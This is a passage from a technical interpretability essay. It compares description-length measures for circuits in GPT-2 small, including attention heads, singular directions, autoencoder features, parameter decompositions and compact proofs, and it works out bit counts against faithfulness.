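The subspace circuit is shorter than the heads and MLP layers together when *a* exceeds 0.84 bits. It is shorter than the heads alone only when *a* exceeds 111 bits, because it saves only 141 explanations over them. The result therefore depends much more on whether the MLP layers need explaining than on the choice between heads and singular directions.

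### What a label costs

A ten-word label takes about 100 bits, at roughly ten bits per word. Labelling all 3,213 singular directions would take 321,300 bits, twenty times as many as naming them takes. Labelling every direction in the 26 heads would take slightly more.

But a head may not need 129 labels. Wang and colleagues describe a name mover in one sentence, and if that sentence is accurate enough, the head's directions need no separate explanations. With one label per head, the circuit takes about 2,700 bits to describe. Naming the singular directions takes more than that, so this subspace circuit would be longer even if its labels took no bits at all. A subspace circuit with one label per direction would need to have only about 24 directions to be as short.

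The case for subspaces therefore depends on the head labels being wrong or incomplete. The labels for the S-inhibition heads are incomplete, since these heads send two separate signals. Two more labels and the two coefficients that Wang and colleagues fitted could fix this, adding a few hundred bits to the description. A head that combined dozens of unrelated functions would be harder to label, and a list of its directions might be shorter. The MLP layers are a bigger gap, because the head circuit includes them without any label and they hold half of the model's trainable directions.

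Reusing labels could make the subspace account much shorter. Ahmad and colleagues find that the first QK direction of head 9.6 picks out the first token regardless of the task, and that a direction in head 10.0 behaves similarly. They also say the direction that separates people from actions keeps its role across tasks. If 200 labels were enough for all 3,213 directions, writing the labels would take 20,000 bits, and assigning one to each direction would take about 24,600. With the names, the total would be about 60,000 bits instead of 337,000. Heads can share labels too, so reuse favors subspaces over heads only if directions repeat more often than heads do.

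A label also has to be accurate. More than a third of the signals that Franco and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small failed a lenient test of readability. A vague label is short, but a reader who relies on it will predict the direction's behaviour badly, and the corrections add to L(D | M).

### Formulas for one input at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an autoencoder's active features as a message about one activation vector. The message has to state which features are active and how strongly:

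```
bits per token ≈ active features × (B + log2 D)
```

D is the number of features in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits used for each activation's strength. For an open-source autoencoder on GPT-2 small, 65 of 25,000 features are active, and with B = 7 the message takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits, though the comparison isn't quite even because the autoencoder reconstructs only 93 percent of the variance.

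Their extreme case is a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They put its description length at 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied the 7 bits for strength by the 1,999 bits for the index, and the formula adds them. The correct total is about 2,006 bits, which is fewer than sending the coordinates directly would take. The per-token length therefore doesn't fully show how absurd this dictionary is. The bits needed to describe the dictionary itself rule it out, because it would have more entries than anyone could write down.

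Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because its size is fixed, while the total length of the messages grows with the data. That is reasonable for a large body of text but not for a task with a thousand prompts. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary's 25,000 feature vectors would take 154 million bits, as much as the messages for about 109,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues also count feature vectors as explanations in themselves and leave out the bits needed to put them into words.

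Researchers can already use this measure to choose between autoencoders. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained several on images of handwritten digits and compared their message lengths at a fixed reconstruction error. The autoencoder with the shortest description had learned features that look like pen strokes. Sparser ones had learned something close to whole digits, and denser ones had learned small fragments.

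In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Dan Braun and colleagues apply a similar formula to pieces of a network's weights. A piece can have any rank and can span several layers:

```
bits per input = sum over active pieces of ( log2 C + α × rank )
```

C is now the total number of pieces, and α is the number of bits for each strength. Two rank-1 pieces that are always active together take 2 log2 C + 2α bits to describe separately, but log2 C + α bits as one piece, because a single index is enough. The value of α sets how finely the method divides the network. At α = 0 there is no reason to keep pieces separate, so the best decomposition is the whole network as a single piece. As α grows, all the pieces become rank 1.

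Applying this formula to the IOI circuits requires treating every kept unit as active on every prompt. With α = 8, the description length is about 27,000 bits for the 26 heads, 74,500 for the singular directions, and 174,700 for the heads with all 12 MLP layers. The subspace circuit again falls between the two versions of the head circuit.

The formula is hard to minimise directly, so Braun and colleagues trained their decompositions on approximations of it. They tested the decompositions only on small artificial models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call the method impractical because it needs too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings.

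The successor to both methods, from Bushnaq and colleagues, scales to a language model with 67 million parameters. They warn that a short description of the active weights isn't the same as a short description of the computation. In one theoretical construction, for example, eight circuits that are never active together add up to a single rank-1 matrix. A rank-based formula assigns that matrix the description length of one circuit, although a reader would need eight explanations.

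They also describe a decomposition that would score perfectly even though its pieces have nothing to do with how the network works. It has a separate piece for every training example, built to produce the right output on that example and switched off on all others, so only one piece is ever active. Their rule that inactive pieces must be removable in any combination excludes such lookup tables. Counting the bits needed to describe the pieces themselves would also rule out most of these tables.

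### A bound that includes the interpretation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add the part that those formulas leave out. Their compositional description length has three terms:

```
bits for the wiring + bits for each part + bits for interpreting the parts
```

They prove that the shortest explanation of a model can't be longer than this sum. Someone who knows the parts, how they connect and how to interpret them can work out the explanation, so the explanation can't contain more information than those three things.

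The first two terms are easy to compute. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate them with a linear classifier that has 64 inputs and four outputs, two for the kind of animal and two for its colour. They count 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire in the diagram. Treating the classifier as a single matrix takes 48 bits for the diagram and 2,048 for the weights, or 2,096 in total. A version with separate animal and colour parts takes 1,824 bits. The colour part still uses an internal result meant for the animal part, and cutting this connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

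By the same measure, splitting a head's OV matrix into singular terms shortens the description as soon as a researcher can drop at least one term without losing too much accuracy. Stored as a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix, the OV matrix takes about 786,500 bits as one part. Splitting it into 64 singular terms and keeping all of them adds about 1,500 bits, mostly for the extra boxes. Dropping one unneeded term then saves about 12,300 bits.

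Smaller parts may be harder to interpret, though. Gauderis and colleagues count a split as an improvement if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and parts as it adds for interpretation. Nobody has measured the bits needed for interpretation in a real circuit. Gauderis and colleagues say this number depends on what the reader already knows, and they only conjecture that the important behaviour of capable models tends to be understandable. An upper bound also can't prove which of two circuits has the shorter explanation, since the one with the higher bound might have a short explanation that no one has found.

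Their test of faithfulness would be useful for labels. It requires that someone could reconstruct each part's behaviour from its explanation, to within a chosen error. A researcher could tell a person or a language model that a direction is labelled as a detector of first tokens, ask them to predict its scores on new prompts, and count the bits needed to correct the predictions. The same test on a label for a whole head would show how much of the head's behaviour one sentence captures.

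### Proof length

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure an explanation by how much it shortens a proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.9 percent of the time. You can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million inputs. Someone who understands the model can skip most of that work, but the guarantee is weaker.

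| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the internals | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Separate QK, OV and direct paths | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| How attention depends on token size | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with a low-rank QK matrix | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the model fully if the explanation were right.

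The last row is a test of a singular-direction explanation. The matrix that determines how much attention each number receives has one singular value of about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13. The leading direction means roughly "attend more to larger numbers". Describing the matrix by that direction, with a worst-case limit on the rest, halved the number of unexplained dimensions and lowered guaranteed accuracy by less than three points. It didn't shorten the proof in a model this small, because other steps make up most of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues also found tighter guarantees in models where the leading direction dominated more, so a more faithful approximation does score better on this measure.

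*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. The proofs also don't require choosing a replacement activation, because they assume the most damaging values for whatever the explanation leaves out. This worst-case assumption is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the matrices separately, the errors were small in practice, but their worst possible combination was so large that the guarantee became worthless. The 3,213 singular directions in the IOI circuit are spread over up to 12 layers, which leaves far more room for errors to combine. Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer models without MLP layers, so their results don't include a score for either IOI circuit.

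### Drawing bits against faithfulness

The sum of the two terms of the description length depends on how many prompts the circuit has to explain. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find a circuit for the gendered-pronoun task that has 0.21 percent of the edges, takes about 700 bits to name and has a KL divergence of 0.49. Haider and colleagues used the same method to find one that takes 2,830 bits and has a KL divergence of 0.07. The smaller circuit has the lower total up to about 3,500 prompts, after which the larger one does. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this dependence by setting a required level of faithfulness and looking for the shortest explanation that reaches it. Repeating this at many levels gives a curve of length against faithfulness.

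A researcher could draw the curves for heads and singular directions like this:

1. Use the same test prompts, replacement activations and measure of faithfulness for both kinds of circuit.
2. Train masks for each kind with a range of penalties, to get circuits of many sizes.
3. Write each circuit down in full, including the names, any mask values, any learned directions and the labels. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the precision by rounding numbers more and more coarsely until the error exceeds a set limit.
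4. Rebuild each circuit from its written form and test the rebuilt version, so that any rounding affects its score.
5. Plot the bits against the faithfulness, and compare the two curves at the same height.

*MechRL* (2026) already compares circuits at equal faithfulness, using edge counts. Counting bits instead can change the size of a gap considerably. The two models that Elimadi compared needed 16,000 and 2,000 edges for 95 percent faithfulness on IOI. Naming those edges takes about 32,500 and 10,800 bits, so the difference shrinks from eightfold to threefold. The larger circuit covers half of the graph, which is about where naming the edges takes the most bits, and naming a circuit with even more edges would take fewer. A curve that shows only the bits needed to name the edges would therefore be misleading for large circuits, so the total should also include the length of the explanations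 of the parts.

None of the published subspace circuits discussed so far has a curve of this kind. The singular masks give only one point per task. The table compares those points with the Edge Pruning circuits from Haider and colleagues. It counts only the bits needed to identify the directions or edges.

| Task | Singular directions | Edges between whole components |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15,750 bits, KL 0.21 | 9,570 bits, KL 0.17 |
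| Greater-than | 10,260 bits, KL 0.23 | 3,250 bits, KL 0.04 |
| Gendered pronouns | 7,540 bits, KL 0.13 | 2,830 bits, KL 0.07 |

On all three tasks, the edge circuit takes fewer bits to specify than the singular-direction circuit, even without counting the latter's fractional masks, and it is closer to the full model. The two studies ran their tests differently, so the KL divergences are only roughly comparable. More importantly, the edges connect components that contain 62 to 78 percent of the model's directions. If explaining each of those directions takes more than about a third of a bit on average, the singular directions give the shorter description on every task.

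Bushnaq and colleagues come closest to providing a real curve. They replaced all four MLP layers of their model with learned pieces and plotted the increase in the model's prediction error against three measures of size: active pieces per weight matrix, active pieces per MLP layer, and total active parameters. On all three, their pieces increased the error less than transcoders of the same size did. Most of that advantage may come from the training goal, because it disappeared when they trained the transcoders to match the model's final output too. Multiplying the number of active parameters by their precision in bits would convert the third measure to bits. But these curves describe the MLP layers on ordinary text, not a circuit for one task, and the comparison leaves out whole heads and singular directions.
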